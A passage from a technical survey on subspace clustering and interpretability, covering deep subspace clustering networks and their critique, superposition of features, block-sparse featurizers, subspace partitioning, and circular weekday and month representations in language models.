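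Intersections are harder still. Elhamifar's *Sparse Representation for Manifold Clustering and Dimensionality Reduction* points out that nearest-neighbour methods have difficulty near an intersection because a neighbourhood there contains points from both subspaces. Choosing neighbours by sparsity does not remove the difficulty. Suppose the data are points on the horizontal and vertical axes at ±0.5, ±1.5, ±2.5 and so on. The point $(0.5,0)$ is the average of its neighbours $(1.5,0)$ and $(-0.5,0)$, but it is also the average of $(1.5,0)$, $(0,0.5)$ and $(0,-0.5)$, two of which lie on the other axis. The sum of coefficients times distances is 1 for the correct choice and about 0.80 for the incorrect one, so with a small $\lambda$ two thirds of the link weight goes to the wrong axis. Ordinary sparse subspace clustering makes no mistake here, because $(0.5,0)$ is a third of $(1.5,0)$. Restricting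 self-expression to nearby points loses the information from distant points that makes crossing subspaces separable.

### An autoencoder with a self-expressive layer

The alternative is to transform the data so that the manifolds become flat. For example, the map from $(x_1,x_2)$ to $(x_1^2,\sqrt2\,x_1x_2,x_2^2)$ sends a circle of radius $r$ into the plane where the first and last coordinates sum to $r^2$, so the two concentric circles end up in different planes. Kernel methods use such maps without computing the new coordinates, because self-expression with a squared error depends only on the inner products between points. But the user has to choose the map in advance.

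Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Subspace Clustering Networks*, train a network to find the map. They start from an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder that turns each image $x_i$ into a vector $z_i$ and a decoder that turns the vector back into the image. Between the two they insert a self-expressive layer, which replaces each $z_i$ by a combination of the others. If the columns of $Z$ are the vectors $z_i$, the decoder receives $ZC$ and produces $\hat X$. The loss is

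$$\tfrac12\|X-\hat X\|_F^2+\lambda_1\|C\|_p+\tfrac{\lambda_2}{2}\|Z-ZC\|_F^2,\qquad \operatorname{diag}(C)=0 .$$

The penalty on $C$ is either the $\ell_1$ norm or a sum of squares, and the zero diagonal is optional with the sum of squares. Training adjusts the encoder, the decoder and $C$ together, and spectral clustering then uses $C$ as usual.

The layer has one parameter for every pair of images. For the 2,432 photographs of Extended Yale B, that is 5,914,624 parameters, compared with about 15,000 in the rest of the network. Ji and colleagues therefore first train the autoencoder without the layer, then train the whole network with all the images in a single batch.

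The reported gains were large. On all 38 people in Extended Yale B, the version with squared coefficients had an error of 2.67% and the $\ell_1$ version 3.33%. Sparse subspace clustering had an error of 27.51%, and efficient dense subspace clustering, the best of the existing methods that Ji and colleagues ran for comparison, had 11.64%. An earlier deep method, whose code was not available to them, had a published error of 7.92%. Their network also had the lowest error on ORL, which has only ten photographs of each of 40 people, and on two collections of objects on a turntable. For 20 of these objects its error was 5.34%, against a published 14.24% for the earlier deep method. Sparse subspace clustering on features from the pre-trained autoencoder still had an error of 25.33% on the 38 faces, which Ji and colleagues took as evidence that the gains came from training all the parts together.

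### The case against the objective

Haeffele and colleagues dispute both the reasoning behind the loss and the source of the gains. When $Z$ is fixed, as in ordinary subspace clustering, theorems show that minimising the self-expressive terms gives useful coefficients. The network also learns $Z$, so it can reduce the same terms with any arrangement of points that is easy to self-express, whether or not that arrangement is related to the original manifolds.

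The easiest way to lower these terms is to shrink $Z$ and $C$. If $Z$ is multiplied by 0.1 and the decoder's input weights by 10, the decoder produces the same images, but $\|Z-ZC\|_F^2$ falls to a hundredth of its value. The penalty on $C$ can shrink in the same way, since larger decoder weights also make up for smaller coefficients. Repeating this brings both terms arbitrarily close to zero, so the loss has no minimum. The encoder can shrink $Z$ whenever its last layer uses a common activation function such as the rectified linear unit, for which doubling the input doubles the output. When Haeffele and colleagues ran Ji's code on the faces, the magnitude of the embedding kept falling and training never settled.

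The reconstruction error keeps the embedding informative about each image, but this does little to restrict where the points lie. A flexible decoder can reconstruct the images as long as different images have different vectors. Even a simple encoder can send every image $x_i$ to $0.001\,x_i+b$, with the same $b$ for all of them. The points are then almost identical, yet the decoder can recover each image exactly by subtracting $b$ and multiplying by 1,000.

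An obvious repair is to fix the size of the embedding. If only the total size has a lower limit, exact self-expression with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm puts every point at the origin except two, which are equal up to sign. To see why, let $s_1\ge s_2\ge\dots\ge s_N$ be the lengths of the embedded points. A combination cannot be longer than the $\ell_1$ norm of its coefficients times the longest point it uses. Rebuilding the longest point therefore takes coefficients with a norm of at least $s_1/s_2$, and rebuilding point $k$ takes at least $s_k/s_1$. The total is at least

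$$\frac{s_1}{s_2}+\frac{s_2}{s_1}+\frac{s_3+\dots+s_N}{s_1}\ \ge\ 2 ,$$

and it equals 2 only if $s_1=s_2$ and the other lengths are zero. Setting a minimum size for each coordinate across the dataset, which resembles the batch normalisation common in neural networks, leads to the same collapse. With the nuclear norm or the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squares), the optimal embedding puts all the points on one line.

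Giving every point the same length prevents points from collapsing to zero, but still allows degenerate solutions. Each point's coefficients must then have a norm of at least 1, which is attained only when the point is represented by identical or opposite points. Any arrangement in which every point has an identical or opposite partner is therefore optimal. The graph can have anywhere from one to $N/2$ connected components, and nothing in the objective requires partners to come from the same manifold.

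These theorems describe the best possible value of the objective, which training may never reach. Haeffele and colleagues therefore trained small networks on 100 points from two parabolas. When the total size of the embedded points was fixed, almost all of them moved close to the origin, apart from two on a common line, as the theory predicts. On the real faces the collapse was incomplete, but the self-expressive terms still did not help. One person's photographs were closer to a linear subspace before training than after. The number of training passes was a setting, 1,000 for the 38 faces, so the reported accuracy was measured partway through training and not at a solution of the stated problem.

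### Where the gains came from

Before clustering, Ji and colleagues' code modifies the matrix $C$ that the network produces. It sets small entries to zero, applies the shape interaction matrix method to remove noise, and raises each entry to a power. According to *Beyond Linear Subspace Clustering*, the power is often 4, which turns a ratio of 2 between two entries into a ratio of 16. The procedure has several parameters and no explicit theoretical justification, but later papers on deep subspace clustering use it widely.

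Haeffele and colleagues repeated the experiments with and without this step. They compared the full network with least-squares self-expression on the raw images, and with the same coefficient training on a frozen autoencoder pretrained without the self-expressive terms. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Images | Post-processing | Raw images | Autoencoder only | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
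| Extended Yale B, 38 people | No | 68.7 | 72.0 | 59.1 |
| Extended Yale B, 38 people | Yes | 94.4 | 97.1 | 96.8 |
| COIL100, 100 objects | No | 47.5 | 44.8 | 45.7 |
| COIL100, 100 objects | Yes | 66.5 | 68.3 | 65.0 |
| ORL, 40 people | No | 72.7 | 73.7 | 73.5 |
| ORL, 40 people | Yes | 78.1 | 83.4 | 84.1 |

On the Yale faces, post-processing raises accuracy by 38 percentage points for the full network and by 26 for the raw images. Joint training, the method's main idea, never adds as much as one point over the frozen autoencoder, and on these faces without post-processing it lowers accuracy by almost 13 points. Haeffele and colleagues chose the raw-image baseline's penalty weight by accuracy, which gave that baseline an advantage. The comparison with the frozen autoencoder does not have this problem and is more damaging to the method. The autoencoder seems to help on ORL, where it adds about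 5 points after post-processing.

### Coding rates and later networks

Yi Ma and colleagues use an objective that rewards an embedding for spreading out. The coding rate approximates how many bits it takes to store the points to within an error $\varepsilon$. For $N$ embedded points in $m$ dimensions it is

$$R(Z)=\tfrac12\log\det\!\left(I+\frac{m}{N\varepsilon^2}ZZ^\top\right).$$

The coding rate grows when the points spread over more directions and falls when they line up. Rate reduction is the coding rate of all the points together minus the average coding rate of the separate groups, weighted by group size. Maximising it spreads the whole dataset over many dimensions while keeping each group in few. The points need a fixed length, or the network could increase the rate reduction by scaling them up.

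Suppose two equal groups of unit-length points lie along the two axes of a plane, and $\varepsilon^2=0.1$. With natural logarithms, the rate is 2.40 for all the points together and 1.52 for each group, a difference of 0.88. If both groups collapse onto one line, the rate is 1.52 for the full set and for each group, so the difference is zero. The self-expressive terms alone would not penalise this collapse.

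*Unsupervised Manifold Linearizing and Clustering* (2023), which Ma and Haeffele wrote with others, belongs to this line of work. So does CPP, a rate-reduction method that adjusts the CLIP features as it clusters. In Shinde and colleagues' comparison, CPP had the highest accuracy on both CIFAR-10 (97.4%) and CIFAR-100 (74.0%). Their own local method, which leaves the features unchanged, reached 96.1% and 69.8%, respectively.

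The features account for much more of the accuracy than these differences do. Sparse subspace clustering scored 85.4% on the CLIP features, while its greedy version did no better than chance on the CIFAR10 images themselves. CLIP's training on text had already brought images of similar things close together.

*Exploring a Principled Framework for Deep Subspace Clustering* (2025) responds directly to the critique. It keeps the self-expressive model but adds a regularisation term on the embedding, and proves that this term prevents collapse, which answers the objection about degenerate optima. The paper describes its framework as the first with such a guarantee and reports that the resulting embeddings form a union of subspaces. The guarantee does not by itself ensure that these subspaces match the original manifolds, because a sufficiently flexible encoder could also send points from different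 manifolds to the same subspace. Something else, such as the network's architecture or its earlier training, then has to keep related points together.

Other recent work, including LoomSC, is designed for larger datasets. *A mini-batch training strategy for deep subspace clustering networks* (2025) changes the self-expressive module so that training no longer needs all the images in one batch.

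## One subspace per point or a sum of many

Every clustering method described so far, linear or deep, places each data point on a single subspace or manifold. If language models store features in superposition, an activation is instead a sum of parts from several features. The two assumptions are

$$x\in S_\ell\ \text{ for one }\ell\qquad\text{and}\qquad x=\sum_{g\in A}x_g,\quad x_g\in S_g,\quad |A|=k .$$

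In the second, $S_g$ is the subspace of feature $g$, with dimension $d$, and the active set $A$ contains the $k$ features, out of $G$, that are present in the activation. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, argue that this difference makes self-expression inapplicable in its usual form, because the coefficients for $x$ must involve every active feature and cannot be restricted to the subspace of one. That is correct for the subspaces of single features, but summed data also lie on a much larger collection of subspaces, where self-expression could in principle work.

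### A union with too many members

All activations with the same active set lie in the sum of its features' subspaces, which has dimension at most $kd$. The data are therefore still a union of subspaces, with one subspace for every possible active set. Eldar and Mishali (2008), in *Robust Recovery of Signals From a Structured Union of Subspaces*, count $\binom{G}{k}$ of them. For $G=1{,}000$ and $k=20$ that is

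$$\binom{1000}{20}\approx3.4\times10^{41},$$

and if the features are two-dimensional, each subspace has up to 40 dimensions.

Sparse self-expression would need at least 41 points on such a subspace. If active sets are random, the chance that at least two of a billion activations share the same set is about $10^{-24}$. A typical point is therefore the only one on its subspace, so it has no subspace-preserving solution.

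The subspaces also overlap. Suppose the features' subspaces are orthogonal and have equal dimension. Two active sets that share $j$ features have $jd$ principal angles of zero and $(k-j)d$ right angles, so their affinity is

$$\sqrt{\frac{jd}{kd}}=\sqrt{\frac jk}.$$

Among a million random active sets, the best match for a given point typically shares five or six of its 20 features, which gives an affinity of 0.50 to 0.55. In superposition the features are not quite orthogonal, which raises these values. If the number of active features varies, some subspaces contain others. For example, the subspace for feature 1 alone lies inside the one for features 1 and 2. The affinity between them is then 1, and even the weakest of the usual assumptions about how subspaces are arranged rules out such containment.

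The $\ell_1$ program still returns coefficients for such data, but they mean something else. Let three features be the coordinate axes of ordinary space, with two active at a time. Then

$$(1,1,0)=(1,0,1)+(0,1,-1).$$

Each point on the right shares one feature with the target, and their contributions from the third feature cancel. A link now indicates a shared feature instead of a shared subspace. A chain of such links can connect activations that have no feature in common, so the graph is unlikely to split into separate groups.

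Individual features, however, recur often. In a million activations with $G=1{,}000$ and $k=20$, each feature is active about 20,000 times, so the data contain plenty of information about each $S_g$ even though almost no combination of features repeats.

### Two circular features

A small case shows what clustering by membership can and cannot separate. Suppose a model represents the weekday by an angle $\alpha$ and the month by an angle $\beta$, on circles of radius 1 in two orthogonal planes:

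$$x=(\cos\alpha,\ \sin\alpha,\ \cos\beta,\ \sin\beta).$$

If both features are always active and the angles are independent, the points span all four dimensions. There is one active set and therefore one subspace, so a perfect clustering puts every point in the same group and does not reveal the two circles. PCA on the group does not separate them either, because the four coordinates are uncorrelated and all have variance ½, which makes the variance the same in every direction.

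Cutting the group into smaller clusters gives patches such as "Tuesdays in March". There are 84 combinations of weekday and month, but only 19 values to learn (7 weekdays and 12 months). Bhalla and colleagues proved a general result about such patches for features in orthogonal subspaces. If a set of landmark points covers the summed data to within $\varepsilon$, every landmark is at least $\delta-\varepsilon$ from the first feature's manifold, where $\delta$ is the smallest length of the second feature's contribution. Here $\delta=1$, so every landmark is at least $1-\varepsilon$ from the circle of weekdays, however many landmarks there are.

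If only one feature is active at a time, each point is either $(\cos\alpha,\sin\alpha,0,0)$ or $(0,0,\cos\beta,\sin\beta)$. The points lie on two independent planes, so sparse self-expression provably represents each point using only points from its own plane. Within each plane, the points form a circle.

Between these extremes, suppose each feature is active independently with probability 0.1. About 95% of the activations with at least one active feature have exactly one. The rest have both and form a third group, whose four-dimensional subspace contains both planes. If the points are densely sampled and scaled to length 1, sparse self-expression can separate these nested subspaces. A one-feature point and a two-feature point have an inner product of at most 0.71, so rebuilding either kind from the other takes coefficients with an $\ell_1$ norm of at least $\sqrt2$, compared with about 1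 from its own kind. But these bounds assume that the two features' contributions have the same length. If the month's contribution were a tenth as long as the weekday's, the inner product could reach 0.995, and a slight error could reverse the choice.

### When clustering could still work

Clustering has enough points per subspace if the total number of features is small and very few are active at once. With 10 features and 2 active, there are 45 possible pairs, so 10,000 activations give an average of about 220 points per pair. With 1,000 features and 2 active, there are 499,500 pairs, so a million activations give an average of about two points per pair.

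Language models probably have far more than two active features per token. Bhalla and colleagues trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 4,096-dimensional activations. The autoencoders explained about 85% of the variance with 64 active latents per token. Several latents may represent a single multidimensional feature, so there may be fewer than 64 active features, but probably not as few as one or two.

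Clustering could also work if one feature contributes much more than the rest, because the others then act as noise. In the earlier simulation with 22 subspaces, the LASSO made no false discoveries when the noise was 0.3 times as long as the signal. If 19 other features made orthogonal contributions of equal length, each could be at most 0.07 times as long as the dominant one for their sum to stay within that limit. If all 20 contributions were equally long, the other 19 would together be 4.4 times as long as the signal. Clustering also recovers only those features that are dominant in enough activations.

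Real active sets are not random, and strong co-occurrence would make some combinations of features common enough to cluster. Text about cooking, for example, may repeatedly activate many of the same features. The clusters would then correspond to these combinations, and features that always occur together would stay merged, as the two circles do. Such clusters could be a useful map of contexts, but they would not isolate individual features.

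Intersections offer a way to get from combinations to features. If three features are independent, and clustering finds the subspace of features 1 and 2 and that of features 1 and 3, the two subspaces intersect exactly in $S_1$. Novikov and White (2022), in *Dictionary Learning for the Almost-Linear Sparsity Regime*, use this idea for one-dimensional features, and their method does not need any active set to repeat. For each sample $y_j$, it has three steps:

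1. Multiply every sample $y_i$ by its inner product with $y_j$, which gives more weight to samples that share features with $y_j$.
2. Compute the covariance of the weighted samples and take the $k$ leading eigenvectors, which approximately span the subspace of $y_j$.
3. Intersect this subspace with those of other samples to find the individual directions.

Their proof allows slightly fewer than $n/(\log n)^6$ active features, up to a constant, as $n$ grows. This guarantee is of little use for real models, because for $n=4{,}096$ and a constant of 1 the limit is about 0.01 features. In the hardest cases the method may need about $n^4$ samples, or $3\times10^{14}$ for this $n$, although their results suggest that about $n$ are enough when $k$ is near $\sqrt n$. The theory also assumes that the active sets are random and that coefficients are equally likely to be positive or negative. Subtracting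 one sample from another makes the coefficients symmetric, but doubles the number of active features.

A clustering method can also let each point belong to several clusters. *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2013) links samples that share a dictionary element and looks for overlapping clusters, so that a sample with $k$ active elements belongs to $k$ clusters. *A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2013) similarly searches for large cliques, sets of samples that are all linked to one another.

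A large inner product can reveal a shared element only if $k$ is well below $\sqrt n$. With coefficients of ±1, a shared element contributes ±1 to the inner product of two samples. The roughly $k^2$ pairs of different elements each contribute about $1/\sqrt n$ with random sign, so their sum typically has magnitude about $k/\sqrt n$. For $k=20$ and $n=4{,}096$, this interference is about 0.3, small enough for the test to be informative. The test can also miss a shared circular feature, because two values a quarter turn apart contribute nothing to the inner product.

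### Block-sparse featurizers

Instead of clustering points, one can learn the subspaces of the individual features and fit each activation as a sum over a few of them. Eldar and Mishali showed that, when the subspaces are known, this amounts to finding a block-sparse vector, one whose nonzero entries fall in a few fixed blocks. Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire also learn the subspaces. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, call their models block-sparse featurizers and write the reconstruction as

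$$\hat x=\sum_{g=1}^{G}D_gz_g,\qquad\text{with at most }k\text{ of the }z_g\text{ nonzero.}$$

The $b$ columns of $D_g$ span the subspace of block $g$, and $z_g$ holds the activation's $b$ coordinates in it. With $b=1$, the model is a sparse autoencoder whose latents can take either sign. To encode an activation, the standard version does the following:

1. Apply a linear map to $x$ to get $b$ coordinates for every block.
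2. Compute the length $\|z_g\|_2$ of each block's coordinates.
3. Keep the $k$ blocks with the greatest lengths and set the others to zero.

Training adjusts the linear map and the matrices $D_g$ to minimise $\|x-\hat x\|_2^2$. The selection depends only on each block's length, so rotating the axes inside a block changes nothing, and the unit of analysis is the subspace. For a circle of weekdays, the length of $z_g$ would indicate whether a weekday is present, and its direction which one. A second version makes the columns of each $D_g$ orthonormal and uses the transposed matrices as the encoder. A third replaces the fixed $k$ with a penalty on the sum of the blocks' lengths.

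Fel and colleagues tested the models on artificial data with known features. They placed 128 features in a 128-dimensional space, half of them line segments and half curved shapes such as circles, spheres and helices. The dimensions of the features' subspaces add up to about 240, so the subspaces cannot all be orthogonal. Each of the 300,000 training points is the sum of random values of four features.

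Clustering by active set would fail on these data. There are about 10.7 million possible active sets, so about 97% of the points have an active set that no other point shares. But each feature appears in about 9,400 points, which is enough to learn its subspace.

Fel and colleagues scored each model by matching each feature to the block whose activity best predicts when the feature is present, then measuring how much of the variance in the feature's contribution that block reproduces. The three block-sparse models scored between 0.93 and 0.97, compared with 0.99 for a calculation given the true active subspaces. An ordinary sparse autoencoder scored 0.53, even though each feature could use as many latents as it has dimensions.

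A mixture of factor analysers, which assigns each point to one region, scored 0.38. When Fel and colleagues kept its learned subspaces but fitted each point as a sum over several of them, the score rose to 0.88. The learned subspaces were therefore useful, and most of the error came from allowing only one per point.

Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) got lower scores on similar data in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*. The version of the model with orthonormal blocks averaged 0.77, while an autoencoder with the same number of parameters averaged 0.36. They used three-dimensional blocks throughout, whereas Fel and colleagues reported each model's best setting, which may partly explain the lower scores. The orthonormal version's score stayed at 0.77 when some features tended to occur together.

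The main failure was that one feature often split across two nearly orthogonal blocks. Which features split varied between training runs, and splitting occurred even when the model had exactly as many blocks as features. When the model could use eight blocks per point instead of the correct four, every feature split. This is a serious problem for real networks, where nobody knows the correct number. Jerpelea and Ananthram's remedy makes overlapping blocks compete, so that only one can be active for a given point. On the data with co-occurring features, it raised the share of well-recovered features from 77% to 90%. On two real vision models, they found that most features split among several blocks.

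### What blocks find in real networks

For DINOv3, a network trained on images without labels, Fel and colleagues compared how many bits blocks and individual latents need to describe an activation to a given accuracy. Blocks save bits because there are fewer items to identify. Naming 16 active blocks out of 8,192 takes about 164 bits, while naming 48 individual latents out of 24,576 takes about 497. Larger blocks leave less error but need more coordinates. In the version with orthonormal blocks, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions. Even blocks with room for 16 dimensions used only about three on average, by a measure that gives less weight to directions with little variance.

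InceptionV1, an older image network, provides a check against known structure, because earlier research had found neurons that respond to curves at particular orientations and autoencoder latents that each cover a narrow range of angles. A single block responded to all orientations. As the curve turned, the block's contribution traced a closed loop. A component that cycles once per full turn accounted for 59% of the contribution's variance, and components that cycle two and three times accounted for another 18% and 12%. The feature therefore spreads over several planes, even though a single angle determines its value.

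Fel and colleagues also rendered twelve objects under a moving artificial sun. One DINOv3 block tracked the amount of light on the object and another tracked the amount of shadow, regardless of the object. This is good evidence that a block can represent a factor that combines with many others, since clustering whole activations could easily group them by object instead.

The advantage over autoencoders is less clear when researchers use features to control a model. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes an experiment that changed features inside a robot-control network to make the robot reach for a different object. The table shows how many features the edit needed and how much of the effect of replacing the whole activation the edit reproduced in new scenes.

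| Where the edit was made | Three-dimensional blocks | Effect (%) | Autoencoder latents | Effect (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word for the object | 2.15 | 83.8 | 3.50 | 81.9 |
| Image of the scene | 20.40 | 84.6 | 36.25 | 97.3 |
| Position to reach for | 1.00 | 99.7 | 1.00 | 98.2 |

Editing took fewer blocks than latents in two of the three places, but each block has three coordinates, so the block edits changed more numbers in all three. For the image, editing the latents also had a clearly larger effect.

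These results come from networks that process images, where position, lighting and viewpoint vary continuously. Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity fits language poorly, so their findings do not show that most language-model features have two to four dimensions.

### Partitioning the whole space

Block-sparse featurizers assume that only a few of thousands of subspaces are active at a time. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) instead divides activation space into a small number of orthogonal subspaces that together fill it, so every activation has a component in each. Huang and Hahn assume that each subspace holds a group of mutually exclusive features, such as the possible identities of the previous token, and that different groups vary independently. Features within a group can share dimensions without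 interfering because at most one is active at a time.

Their method learns an orthogonal matrix $R$, which rotates or reflects the activations, and then splits the new coordinates into consecutive blocks. If $h_i^{(s)}$ is the part of activation $i$ in block $s$, and $i^*$ is its nearest neighbour in that block, the objective is

$$\min_R\ \frac1N\sum_{s}\sum_{i=1}^N\operatorname{dist}\!\left(h_i^{(s)},h_{i^*}^{(s)}\right)\quad\text{subject to}\quad R^\top R=I .$$

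The two circular features show why short distances indicate a good partition. With 10,000 points and both features always active, each projection onto a correct plane lies on a circle, and the average distance to the nearest neighbour is about 0.0003. If one plane combines the first and third coordinates and the other the second and fourth, the projections fill squares, and the average distance is about 0.009. The objective therefore favours the correct planes, whereas clustering by membership finds only a single group. This result requires the two angles to vary independently, since otherwise the projections would not fill the squares.

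Huang and Hahn also interpret the objective through entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Rotation leaves the entropy of the whole activation unchanged, so lowering the sum of the blocks' entropies makes the blocks less dependent on one another. Short distances between neighbours suggest low entropy within the blocks.

The objective does not determine the sizes of the subspaces, so the method starts with small, equal blocks and merges them during training. It regularly estimates the mutual information between pairs of blocks (how much one block reveals about the other) and merges pairs above a threshold. Training continues until no such pair remains.

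In an artificial test, a small network compressed 40 features into 12 dimensions. The features formed two groups of 20, and at most one feature in each group was active at a time. The network placed the groups in orthogonal subspaces, and Huang and Hahn's method recovered the division almost perfectly from the compressed activations alone.

Huang and Hahn ran five intervention tests on GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Earlier research had traced where the model holds certain information, such as the previous token or the last two digits of a year. In each test, they replaced one subspace's part of an activation with its value from a different input and measured how far the model's output changed. If one subspace holds the relevant variable, replacing its part should produce most of the effect. They measured how concentrated the effect was with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all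 subspaces have equal effects and close to 1 when one has nearly all of the effect.

Their partition averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for subspaces built from clusters of autoencoder latents, 0.38 for the better of two versions of PCA and 0.21 for a random rotation. They consider values above 0.6 satisfactory. However, the 0.71 comes from the settings that did best on these tests. The clustered latents did better on some individual measures, such as the unadjusted score for the name of a sentence's subject (0.74 against 0.50).

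A further test used prompts that contradict what a model has learned, such as a statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, replacing the contents of one 256-dimensional subspace disrupted recall of the stored answer, "Physics", but had little effect on copying from the prompt. Replacing the contents of a 64-dimensional subspace disrupted copying but had little effect on recall. Gemma-2-2B also had subspaces that mattered mainly for either recall or copying. Nobody has traced the full computation in these models, so this is weaker evidence that the subspaces match variables the models use.

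The partition is much coarser than individual features. Huang and Hahn started with blocks of at least 32 dimensions and only merged them, so Qwen's 1,536 dimensions can hold at most 48 subspaces. A circle of weekdays would occupy a small part of one subspace, and isolating it would require another method. Features that co-occur but share dimensions would violate the requirement that groups be orthogonal.

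## Finding multidimensional features by clustering dictionary latents

Researchers can also look for multidimensional features by clustering the latents of an ordinary sparse autoencoder after training. If several latents together cover a circle that represents the days of the week, their directions all lie near the plane of that circle. Latent directions can therefore fit the union-of-subspaces model, even though activations do not, because an activation that sums many features lies outside any one feature's subspace. There are also only tens of thousands of latent directions to cluster.

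### What counts as irreducible

Engels and colleagues used this route to search for irreducible multidimensional features. They treat a feature as a function that is active on some inputs and assigns each of those inputs a vector. If $a$ and $b$ are two parts of that vector, the feature is reducible when some rotation and shift of the axes gives them either of these distributions:

$$p(a)\,p(b)\qquad\text{or}\qquad w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b)+(1-w)\,p_2(a,b).$$

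In the product, $a$ and $b$ are independent. In the sum, $\delta(b)$ puts all its weight on $b=0$, so a fraction $w$ of the inputs use fewer dimensions. The two terms of the sum must not overlap. A Gaussian cloud is always reducible, because some rotation makes its coordinates independent. A code that gives each breed of dog its own axis is reducible as a mixture.

Real features rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how nearly a feature $f$ meets them:

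$$S(f)=\min I(a;b),\qquad M_\varepsilon(f)=\max_{v,c}\Pr\!\left(|v^\top f+c|<\varepsilon\sqrt{\mathbb E[(v^\top f+c)^2]}\right).$$

The separability index $S$ is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations. The mixture index $M_\varepsilon$ is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions). An irreducible feature should have a high $S$ and a low $M_\varepsilon$.

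For two-dimensional data, Engels and colleagues try 1,000 rotations, estimate the mutual information on a 40-by-40 grid, and search for the best band by gradient descent with $\varepsilon=0.1$. The estimate depends on the grid because the mutual information of an exact circle is infinite. The weekday feature in GPT-2 small had $S=0.95$ bits and a mixture index of $M_\varepsilon=0.475$. Points spread evenly around a circle would have an index of about 0.22, so the weekday points are much less evenly spread.

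### From latents to circles

Two latents at right angles can reconstruct any point in a plane if their coefficients can take either sign, but a sparsity penalty discourages this solution. Reconstructing a point of length 1 halfway between them needs coefficients with an $\ell_1$ norm of 1.41, while a latent pointing straight at it needs only 1. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved that adding any new direction within the plane lowers the expected loss if the $\ell_1$ penalty is not too large. An autoencoder with spare latents should therefore spread them around a circular feature.

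When latents are spaced evenly around a circle, neighbours point in similar directions, and a chain of neighbours can connect latents that point in opposite directions. With ten latents 36 degrees apart, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.81. Linking every pair with a similarity above 0.5 puts all ten in one group, although opposite latents have a similarity of −1.

Engels and colleagues' method has three steps:

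1. Cluster the latents by the cosine similarity of their directions.
2. For each cluster, set all other latents to zero and rebuild the activations, skipping those in which no latent of the cluster is active.
3. Run PCA on the rebuilt activations and examine the projections by eye or with the two indices.

In its first test, on artificial data with two circles in orthogonal planes, the method recovered both circles almost exactly. This was an easy test because only one circle was active at a time, a case that sparse subspace clustering can also handle.

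For GPT-2 small, they used spectral clustering to divide about 25,000 latents from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters, and inspected about half of them. In three of these clusters, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, respectively, were arranged in order around a circle. The circles were usually clearest in the second and third principal components, because the first reflected how strongly the feature was active. Ranked by $S(1-M_\varepsilon)$, the three clusters came 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000. The indices therefore shorten the search considerably, but a person still has to decide which high-scoring clusters are meaningful.

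Mistral 7B's autoencoder had 65,536 latents, too many for practical spectral clustering. Engels and colleagues instead linked each latent to its two nearest neighbours, removed links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected component as a cluster. This gave about 2,700 clusters, of which they inspected about 2,000. They again found circles of weekdays and months, but not of years. The weekday circle had a "weekend" region between Saturday and Sunday, and on the month circle "winter" fell between December and January.

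The weekday latents merged into one huge cluster when the threshold was too low and split into separate clusters when it was too high. Using three or four neighbours instead of two made little difference.

### Which circles the models use

A circle in the activations may have no effect on what the model does. Engels and colleagues tested this by asking models questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 weekday questions and 143 month questions correctly. GPT-2 got only 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions right, about as many as it would by guessing, so these questions can't be used to determine whether GPT-2 uses its circles.

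In the other two models, the researchers took the activation at the day or month named in the question and fitted a linear map from its first five principal components to a position on a circle. They changed that position to the one for a different day or month and replaced the rest of the activation with its average across all questions, so that no other copy of the information could interfere. In early layers, this intervention changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation, especially for weekdays. When they tried positions all over the plane in Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

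Those circles came from the questions themselves, not from clustering. Engels and colleagues tested only one plane from clustering in this way, Mistral's weekday plane in layer 8. They measured the score (logit) of the original answer minus that of the intended new one, so a more negative number means a stronger effect. In layer 8, the plane from clustering gave −2.01, compared with −2.58 for a circle fitted to that layer's activations. In layer 6, the plane still gave −2.32, while the circle fitted to layer 8 had almost no effect, at 0.03. Clustering latents can therefore find a subspace that the model uses, and that works better across layers than one fitted to 49 questions. Locating each day in the plane still required labels.

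### Seven spokes instead of a ring

Engels and colleagues also found that "very early on Monday" shifts the representation slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifts it towards Tuesday. They took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but doubts this interpretation, because clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", also caused shifts about as large as those from clock times.

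Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same length outside the weekday plane moved the prediction by one to two hours, so the model represents the time of day outside that plane. When a sentence didn't make clear which of two days it meant, the activation usually stayed in the direction of one day and moved closer to the centre, rather than settling between the two days.

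Steering the activation around the circle at an early layer also changed the model's later activity in steps, slowly near each day and rapidly between days. Part of this pattern came from the scores of the weekday words, and low sensitivity may not be a reliable sign that an activation occurs in normal use. The clusters in ordinary text are more direct evidence. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted the shift that each context gives to all seven days, the activations fell into seven groups, with few between them.

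Under the definition of irreducibility, seven exact points in a plane count as a mixture, because a line through any two of them contains two sevenths of the distribution. The weekday representation still needs a plane to preserve the order of the days, and the interventions still show that Mistral uses it. But the case that it is a single irreducible feature is weaker than the circular picture suggests. Gupta and colleagues also cite Feucht and others, who show that a model can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without using the circle to compute.

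### Searching for belief states

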